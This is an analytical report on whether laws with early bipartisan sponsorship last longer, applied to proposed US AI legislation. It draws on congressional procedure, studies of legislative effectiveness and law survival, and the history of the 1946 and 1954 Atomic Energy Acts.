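# Early Cross-Party Sponsorship and the Durability of US Technology Regulation

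## The claim, its terms and how a US bill gets its sponsors

A bill in the US Congress has early cross-party sponsorship if its sponsors on the day it is introduced include at least one Democrat and one Republican. Politicians often argue that laws supported by both parties last longer than laws made by one party alone, and some campaigners for AI safety laws have turned this argument into a rule for choosing which bills to back. How long a law lasts matters a good deal for regulation, because a duty on a company has its effect over years, and most of that effect is lost if the next majority repeals the law.

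In 2009, when President Barack Obama was trying to reform health insurance, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said the reform needed bipartisan support to last and avoid repeal within a couple of years. Max Baucus, the Montana Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, warned against using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, because the resulting law would be unsustainable. That June, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan collected both remarks in *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?* and asked whether they were true. By August, Democrats held 60 Senate seats, enough to pass most bills without Republican votes, but Baucus was still negotiating with three Republican senators. He told a Montana newspaper that a bipartisan law would be more durable and have more support around the country, and that the parties could more easily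 fix its mistakes together. Nyhan replied in *The bipartisan sustainability meme* that the idea was plausible and had become conventional wisdom in Washington, but that no empirical evidence showed it to be true.

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, applied the idea to AI, having just released a draft bill together. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece for Bloomberg Government, they wrote that policy for such a transformative technology "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Baucus claimed in his newspaper interview only that bipartisanship helps. Obernolte and Trahan make it a necessary condition, as Wyden did and as Baucus's warning about reconciliation implied, so a single long-lived one-party law would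 count against their claim. Their claim is also about who writes a bill, while the senators were talking about who supports it.

### From sponsor to signature

A House bill has exactly one sponsor, the member who introduces it and whose name appears first. Members who join on the day of introduction are original cosponsors. Any number of members can join later, until the last committee with the bill has reported it. *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025), a Congressional Research Service guide, sets out these rules. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, on July 23, 2026, so it had early cross-party sponsorship. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte announced the introduction in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

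Cosponsoring a bill signals support but does not commit a legislator to vote for the final text, and a cosponsor can withdraw by saying so on the House floor. Early cosponsorship still carries some weight because of its timing. Once the House has numbered a bill and referred it to committee, normally on the day of introduction, the sponsor can change the text only through the amendment process. Before that day the sponsor can change anything, so that is when a legislator from the other party who is considering joining can influence the wording most directly.

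Next the bill goes to committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. The chair can also set the introduced bill aside and put a new draft before the committee. In the House, majority leaders then choose which bills reach the floor. Most of those come up under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote for passage. Reaching two-thirds usually requires votes from both parties.

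Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions. Opponents can therefore filibuster, which means blocking a final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture, a process described in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). At least 16 senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. If three-fifths agree, normally 60 of the 100 senators, no more than 30 hours of consideration remain. The final vote takes only a simple majority, but a bill without 60 supporters for cloture may never reach it. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they will need at least four Republicans to reach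 60 votes on most bills. A simple majority could abolish the filibuster for legislation, but Phillips (2026) notes in *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate* that neither party has yet had enough votes to do so.

Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does.

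These hurdles also protect existing laws, because a repeal is itself a bill. It normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, or a simple majority if it is part of a budget measure, as well as agreement between the chambers and the president's signature. Every federal statute has this protection, whoever sponsored it, so any durability that early sponsors add would be in addition to this baseline.

Many proposals become law as part of another bill. Senators can usually offer amendments unrelated to a bill's subject, and either chamber can replace the other's text with its own. The final law may therefore have a different sponsor and different cosponsors from the original proposal, in which case looking them up will give the wrong answer about where the proposal came from.

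### Riders, sunsets, preemption and policy without a statute

A rider is a policy provision that legislators attach to a spending bill or to another bill that has to pass. The provision then doesn't need a separate vote on its merits. A rider that only restricts one year's spending expires with that year's funding unless Congress repeats it.

A sunset is a date on which a law or provision expires unless the legislature renews it. It helps a law's opponents, who only have to block renewal instead of assembling a coalition to repeal the law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can also have a sunset. According to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years.

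Presidents and agencies can also make policy without a new statute. An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, but the president's authority to do so is long accepted. A president can issue an order quickly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* observes, but a successor can reverse it just as quickly. In the report's example, Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each reversed the same policy by order, Bush and Obama within weeks of taking office. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* notes that a new president can undo many things quickly but cannot repeal a statute by order. Agency rules are harder to reverse than orders but easier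 to reverse than statutes. An agency adopts them under powers that a statute gives it, and a new administration that wants different rules usually has to go through rulemaking again. Orders and rules have no cosponsors, so the claim about early sponsorship applies only to statutes.

### Three things "bipartisan" can mean

"Bipartisan" can describe a bill's sponsors at its introduction, the votes at its passage, or the party control of the House, the Senate and the presidency at the time. People switch between these meanings, often within a single speech, but a bill can easily be bipartisan in one sense and not in another. For example, a bill introduced with one Democrat as its only sponsor can pass with nearly every vote in both chambers, while a bill with equal numbers of sponsors from each party can die in committee.

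Government is divided when no single party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress. A law's enacting coalition consists of the legislators, chambers and president whose agreement made the bill law. Under divided government, that coalition almost always includes members of both parties, regardless of who first sponsored the bill. The US will have divided government from January 2027, with Democrats controlling the House and Senate and Donald Trump, a Republican, as president.

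Vote totals can also mislead. In June 2009, when Democrats held 59 Senate seats, a bill could get 60 votes with the support of one Republican. In early 2001, when Republicans held 50 seats, 60 votes required at least ten Democrats. Nyhan raised this objection to measuring bipartisanship by the size of a majority. Sponsor lists have a similar defect. A bill introduced by forty Democrats and one Republican is cross-party from its first day, even if no other Republican supports it.

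### What it means for a law to last

Durability is how long a law's central duty stays in force and the people responsible keep carrying it out. The central duty is the main thing the law requires someone to do. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, for instance, would require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them.

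Congress can end or weaken such a duty by repealing it, letting it expire at its sunset date, or amending it to cover fewer companies or carry no penalty. It can also leave the text unchanged but deny funding to the office that enforces it. Even with funding, the office may not act. Defunding and non-enforcement don't change the text, so someone reading the statute would think the duty was still in effect. Federal preemption similarly leaves a state law on the books but without force.

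The Affordable Care Act, which came out of the 2009 fight, passed without Republican votes. Whether it proved durable depends on whether one counts the survival of the law or of its individual provisions. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that Republicans fought the law for ten years in several arenas, including state legislatures and the courts. It survived, he said, but Congress undid the requirement to buy insurance, the tax on high-cost health plans and an advisory board that economists had counted on to restrain spending. Wyden's fear of repeal within a couple of years therefore did not come true, but Baucus's less specific worry did, at least in part.

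Researchers who study many laws at once often look at amendments, which are easier to date than neglect. They estimate the amendment hazard, which is the chance that Congress significantly changes a law in a given year if it has not done so before. This is an imperfect measure of durability because an amendment can strengthen a law. Baucus listed easier repair among the benefits of bipartisanship. If he was right, Congress might amend cross-party laws more often than others and improve them by doing so.

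### Why early sponsors might help

The most direct reason is that concessions take away the motive for repeal. A legislator from the other party asks for changes before signing on, the sponsor removes whatever that party minds most, and the next majority finds less in the law to attack. Nyhan separates this from a second possibility, that a law with a broad coalition lasts because its opponents need more votes to change it. A cosponsor who signs without asking for anything adds no durability if concessions are what make the law last, but the history of the drafting hardly matters if the reason is the number of votes needed.

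Another reason is that members who helped write a law have claimed credit for it in their campaigns, and would have to attack their own record to repeal it. Patashnik makes the converse point that parties are good at mobilizing opposition, and that a party that was angry when a bill passed, and stays angry, will probably try to undo the law when it returns to power.

Sponsors from both parties can also help a law after it passes. Committee chairs come from the majority party and decide what their committees take up. A law with a champion in each party has a supporter in the majority party after any election, provided that the champions are still in office. House members face election every two years, so a law meant to last for decades may outlast its champions' time in Congress.

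### Why they might not

Compromise can damage the law itself. Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in a 1989 essay that the losing side in a fight over a new agency tries to make it ineffective, rather than just asking for a milder version. According to Wikisum's notes on Moe, a graduate students' summary of the essay, opponents want structures that let politicians interfere with the agency and procedures that let the industry appeal and delay. His examples include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, on which business groups imposed a fragmented structure through political compromise. Moe also thought that these first choices about structure normally outlast later ones. Together, these points weaken the case for the claim, because a compromise could produce a law that lasts very well but does little.

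Early cross-party sponsorship could produce a law that does not last. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws passed by strong, unified coalitions, which can entrench the policies they prefer.

Vague text is a related danger. Two parties that disagree about a duty can still agree on a word such as "reasonable" and leave an agency to settle what it means. The statute's wording then stays the same for years while what it requires in practice changes with each administration.

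Another objection is that laws with early cross-party sponsors do last longer, but not because of the sponsors. On some subjects, few legislators want to defend the conduct being regulated, no large industry loses much, and members of both parties are glad to put their names on the bill. A law on such a subject would probably have lasted even with a single sponsor. Testing this would require pairs of laws on equally contentious subjects, one with early sponsors from both parties and one without, and few such pairs exist.

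Patashnik's research finds that policies last when, after passage, they create groups with a stake in them and when consumers or companies make investments that are hard to reverse. A law backed by only one party can have these effects. He still calls the lack of any buy-in from the other party "a problem", but he thinks the organized interests around a law matter more in the long run than its popularity at passage. They may also matter more than its list of sponsors.

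### Two questions

The claim conflates two effects that early cross-party sponsorship may have. It may help a bill pass, and it may help the law last once it has passed. The chance that a bill becomes a lasting law is the chance that it passes multiplied by the chance that it lasts if it passes.

A hypothetical example shows how easily a bill's chance of passing can be confused with a law's durability. Suppose that 10 of every 100 bills with early cross-party sponsorship become law, compared with 2 of every 100 other bills, and that half the laws in each group are still working after ten years. Every 100 bills with early cross-party sponsorship then produce five lasting laws, compared with one for every 100 other bills. Someone who counted only lasting laws would credit the sponsorship with making laws durable, although it affected only passage. A coalition choosing among bills might still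 want such sponsors, since a bill has to pass before it can protect anyone, but it would need to find out separately what keeps a law in force. It would also need to know what the sponsors conceded to win each other's support, because a bill can pass and last even after its central duty has been reduced to very little.

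## What studies of many bills and laws have found

Political scientists have mostly studied the passage of bills separately from the survival of laws. Extensive research on passage shows that legislators who attract cosponsors from the other party get further with their bills. Fewer studies examine survival, and they define "bipartisan" differently, such as by party control at enactment or the size of the final vote.

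### Getting bills through

The broadest evidence from Congress covers every public bill introduced between 1973 and 2016. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, calculated the share of cosponsors from the party opposite the sponsor's for each bill with at least one cosponsor. They then averaged these shares for each member in each two-year Congress. For example, Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, introduced five House bills in 2013 and 2014, two of which attracted cosponsors. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one bill and two of the three on the other, so his figure was the average of 0.4 and 0.667, or 0.533.

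The paper compared this figure with the member's Legislative Effectiveness Score, which summarizes how far a member's bills get from introduction to law. The average score is 1.0. The standard score gives a member no credit for text that becomes law inside another member's bill.

Members who are good at finding allies may also be good at passing bills for other reasons. The study therefore compared each member's record across Congresses and adjusted for seniority, ideology, party status, committee posts, electoral margin and the average number of cosponsors. An increase of one standard deviation in the cross-party share, about 19 percentage points, was associated with a rise of 0.08 in a House member's score and 0.06 in a senator's, or 8% and 6% of the average score. A House member would need about one and a half more terms of seniority to gain as much, and a senator about three and a half.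 These gains are useful but small compared with the 2.8-point rise associated with chairing a House committee, which is more than thirty times the House gain.

In both chambers, members' scores rose with the share of their cosponsors who came from the other party, peaked when that share was about half, and fell when too few members of their own party signed on. Most members had a share below that peak. Even in the 1970s and 1980s, when cross-party cosponsorship was highest, the median share was only about 30% in the House and 40% in the Senate.

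The benefit did not change appreciably with the passage of time, the size of the majority or the ideological distance between the parties. Over the whole period, members who drew their cosponsors mainly from their own party did worse, which counts against a rival theory that party leaders reward bills that excite their own side. Leaders have sometimes worked this way, however. Dennis Hastert, a Republican Speaker of the House, would advance only bills that most of his own party supported.

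Harbridge-Yong and colleagues think cross-party cosponsors signal to committee chairs that a bill is worth their limited time. They also think the sponsor often removes whatever the other party finds most onerous, and a score based on the bill's progress does not measure these concessions.

Passing a bill also doesn't mean that it will last, as examples in the paper show. The paper describes how Senator Ted Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, found Republican partners for his priorities, including Dan Quayle for a job training law in 1982 and President George W. Bush for the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. Congress replaced the job training law in 1998 and No Child Left Behind in 2015.

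The study compares legislators rather than bills, so it shows that members do better in Congresses when more of their cosponsors come from the other party, but not that any particular bill did better because of its cosponsors. It also counts cosponsors regardless of when they joined. Bills pick up cosponsors as they advance, so a simple count would have risen with success almost automatically. To avoid this, the study uses the share of cosponsors from the other party, but that works only if early and late joiners come from the two parties in the same proportions. If members of the other party tend to wait until a bill looks likely to pass, success raises the share rather than the other way around.

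This matters because most cosponsors join after a bill is introduced. Dobson and Lollis (2026), in *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024*, found that only 36% of about 2.5 million cosponsorships on 147,669 House and Senate bills dated from the day of introduction. A study that counts every cosponsor therefore mostly measures support that came after the sponsor had settled the bill's original text.

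Dobson and Lollis built their scores from original cosponsors alone. One score is the average share of original cosponsors on a member's bills who came from the other party, and another is the share of a member's own original cosponsorships that went to the other party's bills. They calculated both overall and for 34 policy areas. The share of other-party cosponsors that members attracted stayed fairly stable over the four decades, but it was higher on subjects such as international affairs than on subjects such as education. They also found that Congress's own website labels 28,760 cosponsorships as original even though the members joined later, so a reliable check for early cross-party sponsorship involves comparing the date each cosponsor joined with the date the bill was introduced.

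Measuring the share of cosponsors from the other party gives little weight to a single token cosponsor, whereas a yes-or-no measure would count that cosponsor in full. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version, the proportion of a member's bills with at least one cosponsor from the other party, and their result held. Apart from the timing, that version is close to the test that AI safety campaigners propose. Nobody has published the same analysis for original cosponsors only, though the Dobson–Lollis data could be used for it.

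Results from the states are similar but weaker. In *The Bipartisan Path Revisited*, Dobson (2025) repeated the congressional analysis on 401,720 bills introduced in 43 state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. She left out seven states where cosponsorship means little or the records are poor, including Nebraska, whose legislature is nonpartisan, and Kansas, where committees introduce most bills. A legislator whose share of cosponsors from the other party rose from 0% to 100% would gain 0.164 points of effectiveness, about 15% of a standard deviation. Few legislators ever make so large a change. Without the statistical adjustments, the estimate was half as large and not statistically significant.

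As in Congress, the benefit in the states peaked when a little under half of a legislator's cosponsors came from the other party. Dobson found modest evidence that the benefit is smaller where the majority is very secure, as one would expect, since a party with a large, safe majority can pass bills by itself. The amount of cross-party cosponsorship also varied widely between states, so an average over 43 legislatures is a poor guide to what a Republican cosponsor would add to a bill in California, or a Democratic one in Texas.

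Early support may also help a bill that fails, since legislators often reintroduce failed bills in the next Congress. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) traces reintroduced bills from 2003 to 2023 by looking for reused text. It argues that members are more likely to reintroduce a bill that had many cosponsors, particularly if some joined early or sat on the relevant committee, and it finds strong support for the general idea that signals from colleagues and the public guide the decision. But the argument is about how many cosponsors a bill has and when they joined, so it would apply equally to a bill whose early cosponsors all came from one party.

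One regression on AI bills seems to contradict the rest. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin presented *From Proposals to Enactment* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They collected 150 federal AI bills introduced between 2017 and August 2025. Three had passed, none of them on AI safety, and 89 had stalled in committee. They estimated which of 12 characteristics predicted stalling. The clearest predictor was the number of sponsors, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (coefficient 0.81, p = 0.027). Bipartisan bills were somewhat less likely to stall, but that estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero (coefficient −0.33, p = 0.57).

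A reader could reasonably give little weight to the poster's result on numbers.

Testing 12 unrelated characteristics gives a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. Khan and colleagues describe using a Bonferroni correction for this, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004 for 12 tests. The published p-value is above that threshold, so it is not significant unless it has already been corrected, and the spread of the other p-values suggests that it has not.

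Their explanation is that a broad coalition brings more debate and slows a bill down. It is at least as likely that the delay produces the cosponsors, since a bill that sits in committee for two years has two years to collect them. In that case, a coalition has no reason to turn cosponsors away.

### How to measure survival

Researchers can study how long laws last without amendment using methods that epidemiologists use to study patients' survival. They record when each law passed and when, if ever, Congress changed it, and then estimate the amendment hazard, which is the probability that a law not yet amended will be amended in a given year. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the share of laws still unamended after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

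Small differences in the hazard add up over time. For illustration, one group of laws might have a hazard of 4% a year and another a hazard of 6%.

| Years since passage | Untouched at 4% a year | Untouched at 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 73% |
| 10 | 66% | 54% |
| 20 | 44% | 29% |
| 30 | 29% | 16% |

Half of the laws in the 4% group are still untouched after 17 years, compared with 11 years for the 6% group. The groups would look almost the same in any single year, so a researcher needs many laws or a long period to tell them apart.

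A real law's hazard changes over time. It may be low while its authors hold power and much higher after they lose an election. Survival models allow for this by estimating how the hazard depends on conditions at enactment and in each later year. They can also use laws that Congress has not yet amended. If a law passed ten years ago and hasn't been amended, the model can use the fact that it has lasted at least ten years, even though nobody knows how long it will last. Leaving such laws out would make laws look more fragile than they are.

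### Which laws Congress amends

Maltzman and Shipan studied significant federal laws and found that diverse coalitions make less durable ones. This finding depends on their measure of diversity, which was based on conditions on the day of enactment, in particular whether government was divided and how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically. Congress was less likely to significantly amend laws passed under unified government or when the two chambers disagreed less. Their explanation is that a cohesive coalition can write a cohesive policy and protect it against later change.

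Congress was quicker to amend the laws that both parties had needed to agree on, so this result counts against the claim if "bipartisan" refers to the enacting coalition. It is weaker evidence about early cross-party sponsorship, which also occurs when one party controls Congress and the presidency. A Democrat and a Republican who agree on a text before introducing it may well produce a more coherent law than a House and a Senate that bargain over rival texts at the end of a session. Measures of party control and the distance between the chambers cannot distinguish these two ways of making a law.

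Maltzman and Shipan also found, as Nyhan reported in 2009, that Congress was more likely to amend laws that had passed by relatively narrow margins, which fits the claim better. They measured each law's margin by the percentage voting yes on final passage in the House or the Senate, whichever vote was closer. They also used length as a stand-in for complexity and found that Congress amended longer laws more often. Sponsors who win over the other party by adding exceptions and special procedures might therefore make a law more likely to be amended, since each addition makes it longer.

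Nyhan objected that a margin does not show which party the votes came from. He then contacted Shipan, who did a preliminary reanalysis using the number of minority-party votes against each bill. Unlike the margin, that number had no statistically significant effect on amendment.

These results are compatible because a law's opponents can come from either party. Suppose that Law A and Law B both pass the Senate by 60 votes to 40. All 40 opponents of Law A belong to the minority party, while Law B is opposed by 25 minority senators and 15 from the majority. If narrow margins predict amendment and minority opposition does not, then splits within the majority may make a law vulnerable. That would also fit the finding that unified coalitions make durable laws.

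This reading is a guess, and the reanalysis is too limited to settle the matter. Shipan produced it quickly to answer a question, and Nyhan reported only whether the effect was significant, not how large it was. A real effect could have been too small to detect in the data. Still, the reanalysis is the most direct evidence available on whether votes from the other party protect a law, and it does not support the claim that they do.

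### Amendment is not always damage

Maltzman and Shipan counted a law as changed whether Congress had strengthened or weakened it, so a law's recorded duration ends whether an amendment doubles its fines or abolishes them.

The difference could even reverse a comparison. Suppose Congress amends 6% of cross-party laws each year, and two-thirds of those amendments strengthen the laws and the rest weaken them. Suppose it amends only 4% of one-party laws each year, but three-quarters of those amendments weaken them. The yearly chance of being weakened is then 2% for a cross-party law and 3% for a one-party law. If strengthening a law does not affect its later risk, 67% of the cross-party laws will not have been weakened after 20 years, compared with 54% of the one-party laws. A study that counted all amendments would make the cross-party laws look less durable, even though their duties were more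 likely to stay in force.

No evidence shows that the real numbers look like this, but Maltzman and Shipan's main result does not rule it out, and the possibility resembles Senator Baucus's point about easier repair. To test it, researchers would have to record the direction of each amendment, which takes judgment because a single amendment may both widen a law's coverage and soften its penalties.

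An unamended law that has lost its force through defunding or non-enforcement also still counts as a survivor. Courts, too, can change what a law requires. In *Stepping on Congress*, Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2014) studied which major laws come before the courts for interpretation, and how soon. Divided government and disagreement between the chambers at enactment both made courts more likely to take up a law. The same conditions were associated with laws being amended sooner. One plausible reason is that legislators who cannot agree leave the disputed point vague, and judges then have to settle it. Because a court may read a law broadly, court review is also evidence of change more than of damage.

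### Which laws Congress repeals

Repeal is easier to interpret than amendment because it normally ends the duty the law imposed. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) listed major repeals from 1877 to 2012. No government publication lists such repeals, so they searched historical newspapers and reference works. Their cases include the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal laws after Republicans won Congress in 1994.

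They found that repeal depended most on partisan conditions in the Congress doing the repealing. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned from a long spell in the minority, and each condition strengthened the other's effect. According to the model, when Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after many years in the minority, an increase of one standard deviation in their unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

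This pattern matches Patashnik's warning about parties that lose a fight and stay angry. A party that has spent years out of power dislikes many of the laws passed in that time, and if it is united, it can agree on which to repeal. If early cross-party sponsorship protects a law, the effect would probably appear when such a party returns to power, because it might spare a law that some of its own members helped write. Ragusa and Birkhead describe no test of this, but they found that repeals became more likely as voters replaced the members of the enacting coalition. That suggests any protection a sponsor provides may end when the sponsor leaves Congress.

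They also found that a wide ideological gap between the House and Senate made repeal less likely, because both chambers must agree to a repeal, as with any other bill. A gap at enactment therefore seems to leave a law more open to amendment, while a gap in later years protects it from repeal. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. Anyone comparing cross-party laws with others would need to check whether one group contained more tax laws.

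### Inertia and the usual level of agreement

Policies can also last without much agreement behind them. Some of the best evidence comes from US state referendums that passed or failed by a couple of percentage points. Proposals that barely passed are otherwise much like those that barely failed, so later differences between them mostly reflect the result of the vote. Among policies in close state referendums since 1900, just under 80% of those that barely passed were in force a century later, in their original form or another version, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

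Narrow victories can therefore have very long effects. This may not contradict Maltzman and Shipan's finding on narrow margins, because a policy that survives in modified form counts as in force in the referendum figures but as amended in theirs. The best explanation for the persistence is that public attention moves on after the vote and few people have a reason to reopen the question. Policies that later attracted more interest were less persistent. A law on a subject that stays in the news, as AI probably will, may benefit less from inertia than most.

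Legislation in Congress follows a broadly similar pattern, except that proposals that fail there often pass later in a weaker form. A coalition that rejects a compromise bill now may therefore get another compromise bill in a few years rather than nothing.

Agreement between the parties is also more common than one might expect from the news. From 1973 to 2016, when the House held a recorded vote on a bill that later became law, on average more than 71% of the minority party's members voted for it, and this was true in every Congress. On landmark laws the average was 66%, and it fell below half in only two Congresses, those of 1993–94 and 2009–10, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues point out that support from both parties is close to inevitable for bills that become law, since one party alone is rarely large or united enough to meet the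 Senate's 60-vote threshold.

One can argue from these figures that if most laws already have the consent of both parties, a new majority will want to undo relatively few of them, and federal policy will change less from one election to the next than the campaigns suggest. But this stability would come from agreement at passage, which a bill can win without an early cosponsor from the other party. The figures also mean that most long-lived laws would have had votes from both parties even if those votes did nothing to make the laws last.

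### The test nobody has run

None of these studies tests whether laws with early cross-party sponsorship last longer than other laws. The idea nevertheless appears in academic writing as an established result. Dobson and Lollis write that legislators who work across party lines produce more durable legislation, citing Maltzman and Shipan. The finding on narrow votes gives this claim some support, while the finding on diverse coalitions counts against it, but neither finding concerns sponsors.

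A proper test is possible with existing data. A researcher could take the laws passed since 1983, use the Dobson–Lollis data to identify those with original cosponsors from both parties, and track whether and when Congress weakened, repealed or defunded each law or let it expire. The hard parts would be tracing each provision to the bill it started in and finding equally contentious laws to compare.

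To have an 80% chance of telling a hazard of 4% a year from one of 6%, such a study would have to observe roughly 190 laws being weakened or ended, assuming two groups of equal size and the usual level of significance. At those rates, that means following about 300 laws for 20 years. Congress has passed enough laws of all kinds to make this feasible, but far fewer major laws regulating technology. For those, the evidence has to come from the histories of individual laws.

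## Atomic energy laws, 1946 to 2025

Congress passed its first law on nuclear technology in July 1946, nearly a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and its latest major one in 2024. The House did not allow cosponsors until 1967, so every earlier House bill lists only one sponsor, however many members supported it. Cross-party sponsorship in those years would appear as a Senate bill sponsored by members of both parties, or as matching bills introduced by a Democrat in one chamber and a Republican in the other.

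### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

War Department lawyers drafted the first proposal, which would have carried the structure of the wartime bomb project into peacetime. Two Democrats introduced it, Andrew May of Kentucky in the House on October 3, 1945, and Edwin Johnson of Colorado in the Senate. The May–Johnson bill provided for nine part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator, who could be a serving officer. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb objected that the military would keep control of nuclear research, and particularly disliked the ten-year prison penalty for security violations. Their campaign slowed the bill while Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held it up in the Senate through a parliamentary maneuver, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

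President Harry Truman, a Democrat, then withdrew his support. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee, which he chaired, and on December 20 he introduced a substitute bill that called for five full-time commissioners. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a California Democrat, sponsored it in the House. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed McMahon's bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small, as Atomic Archive also recounts.

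No Republican sponsored either version, but Republicans did much to shape the final text. Vandenberg and four other Republicans sat on McMahon's committee. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the more conservative members tightened the bill's secrecy rules. An amendment by Vandenberg created a Military Liaison Committee, which let the armed forces advise the commission on defense matters without holding seats on it. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on June 1, without opposition.

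The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79 on July 20, with a provision putting a military representative on the commission. When the two chambers met to settle their differences, senators led by Vandenberg insisted on an all-civilian body, and the House backed down, as Time reported. In those negotiations, Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, spoke for 90 minutes in defense of the Senate's strict patent rules, according to a 1948 article by Byron Miller, who helped write the law, cited in Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reproduces a photograph of the August 1 signing, in which Millikin, two other Republican senators, and Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the rival bill, stand behind Truman.

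Vandenberg behaved much as the concession theory predicts. He asked for a change, got it, and then defended the bill against the House. But he did this months after the bill was introduced, so a search for original cosponsors would miss it.

Despite the broad agreement, the law's main economic rule did not last. The act forbade private ownership of reactors and of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel them. Marks, a former general counsel of the Atomic Energy Commission, which the act created, writes in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* that Congress accepted this federal monopoly reluctantly, for safety and security, when competitive atomic power was still many years away. By 1954, he writes, most of the reasons for the monopoly had changed. Reactor technology had advanced, and utilities and manufacturers wanted to work with it as owners. President Dwight Eisenhower,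 a Republican, also wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, which the 1946 act largely prevented.

McMahon and Vandenberg had both died by then. Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican, had helped write the act as a member of McMahon's committee, but he was evidently willing to replace it once circumstances changed, and he became the Senate sponsor of the bill to do so.

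Other parts of the 1946 act have lasted. Civilian agencies still run the nuclear weapons program and license reactors. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is still secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government declassifies it. In 1946, Congress fought hardest over civilian control and put off deciding who should own power plants.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Sterling Cole, a New York Republican, introduced the House version of the new bill on June 30, 1954. He chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a House-Senate committee that the 1946 act had set up. The lead sponsor of the Senate version, Hickenlooper, was also a Republican, and their party held the presidency and both chambers.

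The committee's members were less divided than the sponsor list suggests. In July they agreed unanimously on a bill that let private companies own reactors and use fissionable material. Two Democrats, Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois, did file separate views, and public-power groups argued that it was too early to open the field to companies.

The floor fight was about public power, meaning electricity from government-owned utilities and cooperatives. These supplied nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, up from about 5% in 1932, largely because they had bought cheap power from federal dams. Supporters of public power, mostly Democrats, feared that Congress would give away technology that taxpayers had paid for. They were also angry about the Dixon–Yates contract, under which the Atomic Energy Commission would buy electricity from a private consortium planning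 a coal-fired plant. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), an official Energy Department history, explains that Democrats suspected a scheme to undermine the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that would otherwise have supplied the power.

Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat, offered an amendment to block the contract, which set off "one of the bitterest filibusters ever", according to Time's *Mushrooming Words*. The Senate sat around the clock, and its Republican leader, William Knowland, threatened to force an end to the debate, according to Papers Past's *Long Senate Session*, a newspaper report from that week. Senators rejected Anderson's amendment 55 to 36 on July 21 (Voteview's *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 189*). The House passed the bill 231 to 154 on July 26, and the Senate passed its version 57 to 28 the next day.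 On August 13 the Senate rejected the first compromise between the two texts 48 to 41 (Voteview's *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242*). It accepted a second compromise 59 to 17 four days later, and Eisenhower signed the act on August 30.

Companies gained the right to own reactors licensed by the commission. The government kept ownership of the fissionable material, which disappointed the administration. Public utilities and cooperatives received preference when they applied for commercial licenses and when the commission sold electricity from its own reactors. Marks doubted these preferences would be worth much, since nuclear fuel would probably be plentiful enough for both public and private plants. The Senate had voted to let federal agencies build commercial plants, but the final text forbade the commission to do so.

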